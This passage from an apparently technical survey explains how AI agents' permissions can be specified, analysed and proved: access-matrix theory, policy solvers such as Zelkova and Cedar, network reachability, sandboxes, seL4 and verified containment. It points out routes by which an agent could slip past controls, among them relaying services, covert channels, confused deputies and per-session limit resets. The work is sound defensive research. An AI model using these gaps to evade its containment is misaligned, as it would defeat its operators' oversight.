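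It also matters how the question defines a leak. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, distinguish six versions of the question. In some, a right that appears and vanishes within a single command counts as a leak, and in others the right has to last until the command finishes. Tripunitara and Li find the second kind more intuitive. However, Harrison and colleagues model an indirect read, in which one party reads a file through another, as a command that enters `read` and immediately deletes it. The matrix ends up unchanged although the data may have moved. If a mail service looks things up in a staff database on an agent's behalf, a test that ignores such short-lived rights would not detect the lookup.

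### Why no algorithm covers every system

The proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any Turing machine:

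- Each tape cell becomes a subject, and a right that the subject has over itself stands for the symbol in the cell.
- Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The subject at the head's position has another right over itself, which stands for the machine's current state.
- The last subject has a right called `end`. When the head moves past it, a command creates a new subject.

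Suppose the machine has the rule "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and go to state p". This rule becomes a command on two neighbouring subjects, s and t. The command checks that s owns t and that t has the rights q and X over itself. If so, it replaces X with Y, removes q from t, and gives s the right p over itself. This changes the symbol in t's cell and moves the head one cell to the left.

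At most one command applies at any point, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every matrix could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

Looking for a separate algorithm for each system does not help, because one Turing machine can imitate all the others. This means there is a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix. Tripunitara and Li found mistakes elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but this result still holds. They also proved it for the question an auditor is most likely to ask, whether a named party can get a named right over a named object.

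A program can search for a leak by trying all sequences of commands in order of length. It will eventually find a leak if one exists, but it may run forever if there is none.

It may still be possible to analyze a particular system. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar, but people can prove that particular grammars are unambiguous. There are also quick tests that never pass an ambiguous grammar, though they reject some unambiguous ones. A language designer can write a grammar that passes such a test, and the designer of a permission system can design it to pass a similar test.

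### Restrictions that make the question answerable

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| One operation per command | Yes |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| No deletion or destruction | No |
| No deletion or destruction, and one condition per command | Yes |
| The four take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

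The two rows about deletion come from *Decidability* (2014), a set of university lecture slides. A system can be undecidable even if nobody ever loses a right.

**One operation per command.** Here the shortest route to a leak has a maximum length. With g kinds of right, |S| subjects and |O| objects at the start, Harrison and colleagues put it at

g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

With four rights, two subjects and four objects, the limit is 61 commands. The original proof assumed that deletions never matter, but a party could lose a right and regain it, which is a leak under the proof's own definition. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof and got a somewhat larger limit. The restriction to one operation per command is too severe for most real systems, because creating a file and recording its owner takes two.

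**No creation.** If nobody can add a subject or an object, safety is decidable because there are only finitely many matrices to examine. Still, the same four rights, two subjects and four objects allow 2³² matrices, or about 4.3 billion. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for polynomial space, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems. Every real computer has finite storage, so in a sense safety is always decidable in practice, but the check may take too long to be useful.

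The take-grant model fixes the rules for changing permissions but does not limit creation. It represents permissions as a graph whose arrows are labeled with rights. A subject with the right "take" over something can copy any right that thing holds. A subject with the right "grant" over something can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new things and give up their own rights.

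Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives an example in which A has the grant right over C, and C has a right over B. A can give rights to C but apparently cannot get any back. With C's help, it can:

1. A creates a new object D and has the take and grant rights over it.
2. A gives C the grant right over D.
3. C gives D its right over B.
4. A takes that right from D.

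So the direction of the arrow between two subjects doesn't matter. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) uses this to settle the case in which every point in the graph is a subject. One subject can obtain a right exactly when some subject has it and a path of take and grant arrows, pointing either way, connects the two. Checking for a path takes linear time, because it means visiting each point and arrow about once. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) covers graphs that also contain objects, which cannot act. Rights can pass across objects only through certain patterns of arrows, but the test still takes linear time.

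The test assumes that everyone cooperates, which is sensible for agents that might output anything but too pessimistic for a well-built service. Snyder therefore also asks when a subject can steal a right, meaning get it without any original holder granting it. A subject can do this exactly when it can obtain the take right over a holder. Snyder also works out the smallest number of parties that would have to take part, which would be useful to an operator who trusts some agents more than others.

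The model gains this speed by being crude. Anyone who can grant permissions can grant all the ones they hold, so the model cannot express a rule that only the owner may share a file. Researchers have since found efficient algorithms for some schemes in which owners control access.

The example deployment is easier still if the agent's three permissions stay fixed while it runs, because an auditor then has no commands to analyse and can read the permissions directly from the matrix. The auditor still has to determine the agent's authority through the mirror and the mail service, which the matrix covers only if someone has modelled those services in it.

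### What a monitor can enforce

A policy may also concern the order of events, such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file". Fred Schneider studied which policies of this kind an enforcement point can apply if all it can do is watch a program and halt it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), represents each run of the program as a sequence of steps. Writing ok(σ) when the policy accepts a run σ, he shows that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

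1. **It judges each run separately.** A program complies if ok(σ) holds for each of its runs.
2. **A violation is permanent.** If ok(τ) is false for an unfinished run τ, it is false for every continuation of τ.
3. **A violation happens at some definite point.** If ok(σ) is false, it is already false after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and roughly, they require that some bad thing never happens. This use of "safety" is unrelated to the idea of a "safe" access matrix. Ordinary access control qualifies because the bad thing is a forbidden operation, but a promise that a customer will eventually receive what they paid for does not, because the delivery might still come however long they have waited.

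A policy can meet the conditions and still be impossible for a monitor to enforce. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. A monitor must also be protected from the program it watches and see every relevant step. For "no sending after reading", Schneider points out that someone has to identify every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. In the example deployment, that includes the script that contacts the mail service without making a `send_mail` call.

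Some monitors, like Progent, return an error instead of halting the program. Schneider finds that this does not change which policies a monitor can enforce. He also shows that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, which supports stacking the layers described earlier.

**Information flow** fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and then sends an outsider the word "Hello". If it always sends "Hello", the outsider learns nothing. If it sends "Hello" when the company made a loss and "Good morning" otherwise, the outsider learns about the loss. The log of the run is identical in both cases, which differ only in what the agent would have sent if the report had been different. A monitor that halts some runs could even create a flow, because whether it halts a run may depend on the secret.

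A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents the flow, such as blocking all messages to outsiders once the agent has read the report. The labels in Fides work this way, so they also block some harmless messages. The alternative is to analyse a program's code before it runs, which can cover all its possible runs. An ordinary agent has no such code, although CaMeL's plans are closer to it.

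Monitors that can also hold back actions or insert new ones, which researchers model as edit automata, can provably enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, a rule might require every purchase to have a matching entry in the accounts. A monitor that can only halt the agent has to block a purchase that comes before its entry, even if the agent is about to write the entry. An editing monitor can hold the purchase until the entry appears and then release both. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the purchase and no outside service has already accepted the order.

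### Confinement and covert channels

An operator may want to do more than control named operations and ensure that a program has no way to pass on what it learns. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service and wants to prevent the service from passing it to anyone else. The service could leak the data through files or messages to other programs. It could also use what Lampson called covert channels, which are routes that nobody designed for communication. For example, the service can vary how heavily it uses the processor or the disk, and another program on the same machine can measure the effect.

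Even the bill the service sends to its owner can carry information. Lampson noted that the customer will generally see no sign of a leak.

A program that shares nothing with anyone is easy to confine but rarely useful. If a confined program calls untrusted programs, they must be confined too. In the example deployment, these include the mirror and the mail service. Lampson proposed letting the customer dictate what goes into the remaining channels, for instance by having the system slow a program to a fixed pace. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that operators could close the ordinary channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

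How much this matters depends on the size of the secret. A covert channel that carries one bit per second can leak about 10,800 bytes a day, which is more than enough for a password but far too slow for copying a large database. Anyone who claims that an agent is confined should therefore state which channels the claim covers and, where possible, how fast the others could leak data. The choice and timing of the report-writing agent's package requests form a channel to anyone who can observe the mirror's traffic, even if every requested package is permitted.

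### The confused deputy

Even without a leaked right or a hidden channel, a program can misuse its own permissions on behalf of a user who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it even though the user had no permission to write to it.

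The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and it had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy explains that making the compiler reject names in the system directory is a poor repair, because some users may have legitimate access to that directory. Rejecting only the billing file is also poor, because someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

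Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a resource and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The user has no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't supply one to the compiler. Similarly, `cat < a > b` is safer than `cp a b` because the shell passes `cat` two files that are already open, whereas `cp` receives file names and needs the authority to open the files itself.

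The mail service in the example deployment could be a confused deputy if it looks up staff records for anyone who asks. In a capability design, any lookup the service did for the agent would use a reference supplied by the agent, and the agent would have no reference to the staff database.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities and access control differ fundamentally. They also gave what they describe as the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks within a programming language. A definition was needed because a deputy with two capabilities can still use the wrong one. In Hardy's compiler, fixed code determines which capability goes with which output, whereas an agent's model makes that choice each time, perhaps after reading text from a stranger. Semgrep's *Security Like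 It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents, but they help most when the agent handling the stranger's text holds only those it needs for that job.

Capabilities also don't solve the earlier problems. Someone still has to decide who starts with which references, and holders may pass them on, so we still have to ask where a right can end up, much as in the take-grant model. Capabilities do nothing about covert channels, and a service can still do more with a legitimate request than its caller expects.

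### Designing a policy language that can be checked

A language for access rules needs to be simple enough that a computer can always finish comparing two policies. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, is one of several designed to allow this. The designer has to restrict how permissions can change as well as what a single rule can express. The commands in the access matrix have no loops or arbitrary code, but whether they can ever grant a given permission is undecidable, because parties can repeat them without limit and keep creating new subjects.

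Rules about sequences of events should refer only to steps that the enforcement point can see and stop, and to a bounded amount of history. A limit of one purchase needs only a counter, if all the purchasing agents share it. A rule such as "Tell the customer within an hour" needs another mechanism, because blocking actions cannot cause a message to be sent. If a rule concerns information, the permission language should provide labels or another stricter rule that a monitor can apply, and its documentation should list the channels that the rule ignores.

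The language also needs a way to state whose authority a service is using. Under the rule "The mail service may read the staff database", any caller could use the service to read records that the caller has no permission to read. The rule "The mail service may read a record when the caller may read it" prevents this if the service reliably knows who the caller is.

Agents that create other agents are harder to check because they add subjects without any obvious limit. Capping the number of agents makes the number of cases finite, though checking them may still be slow. A better option is a token format such as Macaroons, in which a holder can only narrow the permissions it passes on. If the new agents have no other source of permissions, an auditor can check the original agent's permissions without knowing how many agents it will create.

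## Automated analysis of access policies and network rules

Without running the agent, an operator can work out what a written access policy and a set of firewall rules allow. The rules stay fixed during the analysis, so the undecidable questions about changing permissions do not arise. The operator only needs to check whether the rules allow any request that they should not. There are too many possible requests to try one by one, since a file name alone can be almost any string.

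### Turning a policy into a formula

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a university course that keeps its files in a folder named `cs240`. Suppose the old policy lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. An administrator replaces it with one that lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students cannot read the answers.

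A request has three unknowns: the person asking (p), the action (a) and the resource (r). Each policy becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

Old: a = read ∧ [(p = student ∧ r = cs240/Exam.pdf) ∨ (p = assistant ∧ (r = cs240/Exam.pdf ∨ r = cs240/Answer.pdf))]

New: a = read ∧ r matches cs240/* ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ r = cs240/Answer.pdf)

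To find out whether the new policy allows anything the old one denied, the administrator gives an SMT solver the formula

New ∧ ¬Old

and asks whether any values make it true. One answer the solver could return is:

p = visitor, a = read, r = cs240/Answer.pdf

The old policy had no rule for visitors, and the exception in the new policy does not apply to them because they are not students. As a result, the rule the administrator added to protect the answers made them available to visitors.

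The opposite question, whether the old policy allowed anything the new one denies, shows how a solver can cover all requests at once. The old policy allows only three combinations of person and file. All three files are in `cs240`, and none of the combinations is a student reading the answers, so Old ∧ ¬New is false for each. Because the old policy denies everything else, these three cases cover every possible name and file. Solvers do this on a larger scale by trying out which conditions in the formula hold, discarding combinations whose conditions contradict each other, and using each contradiction to rule out more combinations. If none is left, no request can satisfy the formula.

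Progent uses the same check to decide whether a policy update narrows the policy. An operator can also use it to test the inclusion condition by writing both the approved policy and the implemented controls as formulas. In the example deployment, the approved policy for mail is "action = send ∧ recipient = Dana", while the formula for a general mail token is just "action = send". The solver would return a message to Bob as an example of something the token allows but the policy doesn't. It can find this example only if whoever builds the model includes a variable for the recipient.

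### Zelkova and policies that interact

Backes and colleagues built Zelkova, which performs this analysis on the policies that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, write for their data and services. Names in these policies can contain wildcards, which makes the general problem PSPACE-complete, like the problem for an access matrix without creation. In practice it is usually easy. Zelkova answered 99% of a sample of a million questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs three solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. Amazon wrote one of the three because the other two could not solve questions such as whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`.

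Zelkova returns "unknown" if its solvers run out of time or the policy uses a feature it does not support, and an auditor should not count that result as a pass.

Zelkova can catch mistakes that are hard to see in a policy's text. Backes and colleagues describe two nearly identical message queue policies that both appear to accept messages only from a named source. One requires the source to match, but the other requires a match only if the request states a source, so anyone can write to the queue by leaving the source out.

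By 2018, AWS services were calling Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, partly to label customers' storage as "Public" or "Not Public". It then returned only a verdict, and showing the user a specific offending request was future work. Other tools were later built on it. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the engine of AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which uses a solver to summarise who has access to a resource.

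Whether a policy counts as public depends on the definition of "public." According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS treats a policy as public if it grants access to anyone outside a limited set of accounts, networks and users that the policy names. This definition doesn't specify how to count IP addresses. If each address counts as a separate trusted party, a policy that lists a range of them may look public.

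Zelkova analyzes one policy at a time, but AWS often combines several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role named Ace, in account 111, wants to read photos that belong to account 222. The policy on the photos trusts account 111 as a whole, and the administrator of account 111 gives Ace permission to read them, so AWS allows the request. But an analysis of the photo policy alone finds that Ace has no access, because that policy doesn't mention Ace. A tool that required both policies to allow Ace would miss this access, which is a more dangerous error than reporting access that doesn't exist.

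Barnett and colleagues modelled how AWS combines its policies, including how one account passes on permissions. They ran about 1,500 test cases through their model, the production code, and a program that followed AWS's public documentation. The model and the code agreed every time. The documentation did not cover two edge cases, and AWS has since changed it. The tests covered combinations of policy types and outcomes, and relied on Zelkova for the meaning of each individual policy. These results are good evidence, but not proof, that the model is right. Their tool now handles about two million requests a week inside Amazon.

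### Cedar

Zelkova was built for a policy language that millions of people already used, whereas Amazon designed the Cedar language for analysis from the start. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that the language's policies have no side effects or general loops, and that rule order does not matter. Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule.

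These restrictions make it possible to translate Cedar into formulas with three properties. The translation is decidable, so a solver can always reach an answer, given enough time. It is sound, so if the solver finds no offending request, there isn't one. It is complete, so any offending request the solver finds is real. Cutler and colleagues say that no earlier authorization language had such a translation. On their example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

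A solver can find permissions that change when someone rewrites an access policy. For example, in a to-do list application, one rule lets all users create lists and see which lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Someone merges the two into a single rule. The solver then returns the example of an intern named Aaron, who can no longer see his own lists because the merged rule excludes interns from both actions.

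The researchers also wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved important properties of the design. Cedar's working implementation is a separate program written in Rust. The proofs cover only the model, and randomly generated tests check that the implementation behaves the same way.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, for instance by referring to a property that a file doesn't have (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). This can surprise people who write policies. Ignoring a "permit" rule is harmless, but ignoring a "forbid" rule may let the forbidden action through. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance by comparing each rule with a schema, which lists the kinds of user, resource and action in the application.

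**Agent tool calls.** AWS's AgentCore service uses Cedar in a gateway between agents and their tools. These controls became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* says that the gateway blocks every call unless a policy permits it. An administrator can describe the rules in ordinary language, and a language model translates them into Cedar. The validator checks the result against the tools' descriptions, and a solver looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. When an administrator attaches a set of policies to the gateway, the solver analyses them together, and the operation fails if the solver finds an error.

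The same analysis can show the effect of editing a policy. In AWS's example, an agent may give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone changes the exception to "includes a limited-edition product and has more than 200 items". The extra condition narrows the exception, though it looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the analysis marks the new policy as more permissive.

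Standard Cedar considers only the current request, so it is poorly suited to rules about the order of actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents that work through many steps. AWS has since added policies that use the session's history, written in an extension of Cedar named Dogwood. For example, a policy can allow an agent to sell shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour.

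However, AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier, and that a new session starts a new count. A limit of one purchase is therefore a limit of one per session. The two purchasing agents in Zhou and Zhang's example could still each buy an item if they ran in separate sessions. Cutler and colleagues' results are about single requests, so they don't automatically apply to rules about histories.

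### Permissions inside a sandbox

Solvers can also check that one environment has no more permissions than the environment that contains it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, divide an agent's machine into three scopes: a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads, the agent itself, and the monitor that enforces the rules. For every entity e, such as a file, process or network socket, they require

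P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

where P(e, Sandbox) is the set of permissions that the sandbox has over e. If a developer lets downloaded scripts write to a folder that the agent can only read, the condition fails for that folder.

Permission to execute a file needs special treatment, because a more trusted scope should run less outside code. Lu and colleagues therefore use a permission called NoExecute, which the more trusted scopes are meant to have. Another permission, Visible, lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it.

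The hierarchy alone doesn't show that the agent's own permissions are suitable, since it would also hold if all three scopes could read the whole disk. ClawLess has further rules for this, and they illustrate how easily such rules can conflict. One rule gives the agent NoExecute for every entity. Another says that the agent's permission for a credential is only Visible. If both rules are read literally, no system that contains a credential can satisfy them. The second rule is probably shorthand, and a solver would find the conflict immediately.

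ClawLess then translates the permissions into limits on system calls, and this translation also has to be correct. For instance, the call `sendfile` copies data straight from a file to a socket, so it needs permission to read the file and write to the socket. If the translation left out the read requirement, the solver would still approve the policy, but the agent could send out a file it wasn't allowed to read. Lu and colleagues assume that the underlying software and hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they acknowledge that no such software or hardware exists in practice. They do not report any tests of ClawLess.

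### Where packets can go

Network analysis asks which machines can send packets to which others. A packet is a small unit of data with a header that gives its source, destination and other details. The example deployment's sandbox might have a firewall with three rules, applied in order:

1. Allow connections to the package mirror on port 443.
2. Allow connections to the mail service on port 587.
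3. Drop everything else.

The analysis starts with the set of all headers the sandbox could send, since the agent might output anything. Rule 1 passes on the headers addressed to port 443 on the mirror. Rule 2 passes on any remaining headers addressed to the mail service, and Rule 3 drops the rest. The headers that get through go to the next device, whose rules reduce the set again. If no headers are left before the set reaches a destination, no packet can get there by that path. Otherwise, each remaining header is a counterexample.

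Header Space Analysis represents a set of packet headers as patterns of bits, in which some bits are fixed and others can be either 0 or 1. It models each router or firewall as a function that takes in one set of headers and produces another, so it can handle devices that rewrite addresses as well as those that drop packets.

Header Space Analysis takes as input how each device currently forwards packets. Batfish instead computes forwarding behavior from the configuration files, so an operator can check a change before making it. Its users can ask general questions about the whole network in a logical language. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) says that the published results for Batfish involve small but complex networks with a few dozen routers.

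Their own tool, Tiros, analyses virtual networks in AWS. Its model consists of a specification and a snapshot. The specification uses more than 240 logical rules to describe how each kind of AWS component behaves, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules. The snapshot lists the machines, routes and firewall settings in a particular customer's network. Tiros combines both with a question, such as "Can anyone on the internet log in to any of these machines?", and gives the result to a solver.

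One version of Tiros represents the network as a graph and the packet as an unknown header. The header is simplified to 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ possible headers. Each connection in the graph has conditions that a packet must meet. For example, a packet can leave a machine with the address 10.0.0.5 only if its source address is 10.0.0.5. A solver looks for a header that can travel from the start to the destination. Tiros sends no packets, so it can cover far more possibilities than a live test, but its results depend on the real network behaving like the model.

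On 10,000 snapshots from customers' networks, the graph version typically took 1.39 seconds and never more than 2.6 seconds. A version that used a different solver typically took 5.1 seconds. In most of the artificial benchmarks, the graph version could handle networks of 100,000 machines. But on one network of 10,000 machines with a vast number of possible paths, it took almost an hour, while the other version took 81 seconds.

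AWS uses Tiros to produce some of the evidence for audits under the payment card industry's security standard. Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund, uses it to check that new network designs contain no path for taking data out. Backes and colleagues do not report how many faults Tiros found, so their results show that the analysis is practical but not how often networks are misconfigured.

### Analysing the example deployment

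For the report-writing agent, the analysis shows that packets from the sandbox can reach only the mirror and the mail service. This correctly describes the agent's direct reach. If the operator asks whether the sandbox can reach the internet, the answer is no, which is also correct because no packet from the sandbox can get there.

Yet the agent can still cause a connection to the internet. Its packet ends at the mirror, where a program reads the request and opens a new connection from the mirror's own address. The analysis can show that the mirror has a route to the internet, but the firewall rules don't show that a request from the agent will make the mirror use that route.

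Tiros already models one behaviour of this kind. People can log in to one machine with SSH, a remote login program, and then log in to another from there. Tiros has a rule that one machine can reach another by SSH either directly or through a chain of machines in between. An operator could write similar rules for services:

reach(A, B) if connect(A, B)

reach(A, C) if reach(A, B) and relays(B, C)

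Here connect(A, B) means that A can send packets to B, and relays(B, C) means that B will contact C on behalf of a caller. The deployment then has four facts:

- connect(agent, mirror)
- connect(agent, mail service)
- relays(mirror, internet)
- relays(mail service, staff database)

Applying the rules gives the same four destinations as the earlier count of transitive reach, or three if relays(mirror, internet) is false.

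The firewall settings are enough to establish the "connect" facts, but the "relays" facts depend on how the services work. An operator who doesn't know how they work can safely assume that every service will, for any caller, contact anything it can reach. Here that assumption gives the correct total of four. In a large company network, it might imply that almost everything can reach everything else, and the operator would then have to investigate services one at a time to get a useful answer.

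Even with these rules, the model doesn't cover what the agent can ask a service to do, such as sending a message to Bob.

### What a positive answer proves

If a solver finds no violation, then no request described by the formal model breaks the stated rule. This is a much stronger result than a long series of successful tests, but it applies only to the model. *FAVA* (2026), which uses a solver to authorise agents' actions, likewise limits its guarantee to the formal abstraction and excludes mistakes in extracting that abstraction from ordinary language. For several reasons, a deployment can pass the analysis and still let an agent exceed its permissions.

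**The model may be wrong.** Analyzing each policy separately would be logically valid but give the wrong conclusion about Ace's access. Comparing the model with the real system on many cases, as Barnett and colleagues did, makes such mistakes less likely.

**The snapshot may be out of date.** AWS Config, a service that checks customers' settings, runs Zelkova again whenever someone changes a relevant policy. A tool that scans once a day could miss a firewall rule that someone adds in the morning and removes in the afternoon. Access can also change without any edit to a policy. In Cutler and colleagues' to-do list application, anyone in a list's group of readers may see the list, so when the owner shares it with the interns, each intern gains access. An analysis of who can read the list has to use current group memberships or consider every membership that could arise.

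**The analysis may omit some systems.** A proof about the AgentCore gateway's policies covers only traffic that passes through the gateway, so it doesn't cover a script that contacts the mail service directly. A correct answer about one system also doesn't establish what is allowed in the next. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else.

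A policy translated by a language model may permit more than its author intended. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band download her new album. A language model might translate this into a formula that lets anyone whose role is band member download it, which would include members of every other band on the site. The formula is valid, and a solver will confirm that the finished policy matches it. Later checks can't find the mistake because they all start from the same misreading.

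Their system therefore breaks the requirements into small statements and asks a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, to approve each one before it writes the policy. In 200 cases with an independent reference policy, its policy was equivalent to the reference in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. However, the system checks only the actions that the requirements mention. If the musician never says who may delete a track, a rule that lets her fans delete one would pass.

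## Machine-checked proofs of the software that enforces the limits

Even if a solver shows that a policy is right, an agent can get past it if the program that applies the policy has a bug. Testing finds some of these bugs, while a machine-checked proof aims to rule them out for every input. Someone writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do, and a proof that the program does it. A checking program then rejects any step in the proof that doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how careful they were. The specification still has to be right, because the checker cannot check whether it matches what people wanted.

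### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, meaning an operating-system kernel cut down to the few functions that need full control of the machine. File systems and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. It can also host virtual machines that run a full system such as Linux. According to the seL4 project's white paper, the kernel enforces the channels through which these machines communicate, so an operator could use it underneath an agent's sandbox.

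*seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) reports a proof of functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code never does anything the abstract specification doesn't allow. One consequence is that the kernel never crashes.

According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the machine. It took 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 27 for each verified line of C. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including research on new methods and tools.

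The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, a later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the kernel's binary code behaves as its C code specifies. It also added proofs about access control and information flow. Functional correctness alone doesn't show that programs are isolated from each other, because a kernel could correctly implement a specification that lets them interfere.

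Even with these proofs, an operator has to choose the right permissions. seL4 controls access with capabilities, so if an operator gives the sandbox a capability for the network card, the kernel will correctly let the agent use it. Someone also has to set up the intended capabilities when the system starts. Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* lists system initialisation among the later extensions of the proof, along with further hardware such as Intel x64. An operator has to confirm that the proof covers the processor and kernel features they plan to use.

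The kernel is also only a small part of a working system. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* set out a plan for using the kernel to gain assurance about systems of around a million lines of code. If the kernel reliably isolates most of that code, a proof about the whole system can concentrate on the parts that matter for security. In the example deployment, seL4 could let the sandbox contact only the mirror and the mail service, but it could not tell a message to Dana from one to Bob, because both use the same channel.

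People wrote the seL4 proof by hand, but language models have since reduced the effort this kind of work takes. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes a proof, reads the checker's error message and tries again, up to thirty times. It proved every statement it was given from four collections of proofs, without help from an expert in the proof language. The surrounding software rejects attempts that drop a statement or mark it as proved without a proof. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports verified versions of more than thirty published algorithms. Neither result is comparable to the seL4 proof, but the 25 person-years that proof took are probably a poor guide to the effort a similar one would take today.

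### Leaving the model unconstrained

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies machine-checked proof to an agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into operations. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the Dafny code, the model is a procedure with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. The verifier therefore has no information about how the procedure chooses a value and must account for every value of that type.

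They represent the framework as a transition system. In state s, the model supplies an action a. The framework produces a boundary event e, such as reading a file, and moves to a new state s′:

s —(a, e)→ s′

If the framework refuses an action, the resulting event has no effect. Every state must have at least one response to every action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines whether a step is acceptable. For the report-writing agent, a step that reads `/reports/q3.txt` would satisfy the policy. A request for a file outside `/reports` would also satisfy it if the resulting event had no effect.

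The proof compares two such systems. The abstract one, M, is a simple description of safe behaviour, and the other, I, describes the implementation in detail. Both accept the same actions. A relation R pairs the states of M with the states of I that they describe, and a relation Q does the same for events. I refines M if three conditions hold:

1. **Initial states.** The starting states of M and I are paired in R.
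2. **Steps.** Suppose two states are paired and I takes a step on action a. Then M can take a step on the same action, and the resulting events and states are again paired.
3. **Safety.** If a step of M satisfies its policy Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies Π_I.

Moon and Varshney also require a proof that M satisfies Π_M for every possible sequence of actions. They prove that every step of I then satisfies Π_I, no matter what supplies the actions.

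To see why, take any run of the implementation. The first condition gives a matching abstract state to start from. The second gives an abstract step for each implementation step, so the whole run has an abstract counterpart with exactly the same actions. M is safe for every sequence of actions, so this counterpart is safe, and the third condition implies that the implementation's run is safe too.

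The model affects the proof only through the actions it chooses, and the proof covers every possible sequence of actions. It therefore holds whether the model chooses actions at random or as part of a long deception, and regardless of the model's training or intelligence. The earlier assumption that an agent might output anything becomes part of the theorem.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph, and the framework moves from one node to the next by following the edge whose label matches the current node's output. They verified this loop for an interface with four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only under a workspace folder, call only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps.

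Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that can see the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, which would prove nothing useful. The pipeline therefore derives the safety properties in a step that sees the interface and a template but not the implementation. Each specification then has to pass three quality checks:

- The Dafny text must be well formed, and the verifier must be able to process it within thirty seconds.
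- When the pipeline strips the proof of its content, the verifier must reject it.
- When a model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, the verifier must reject that too.

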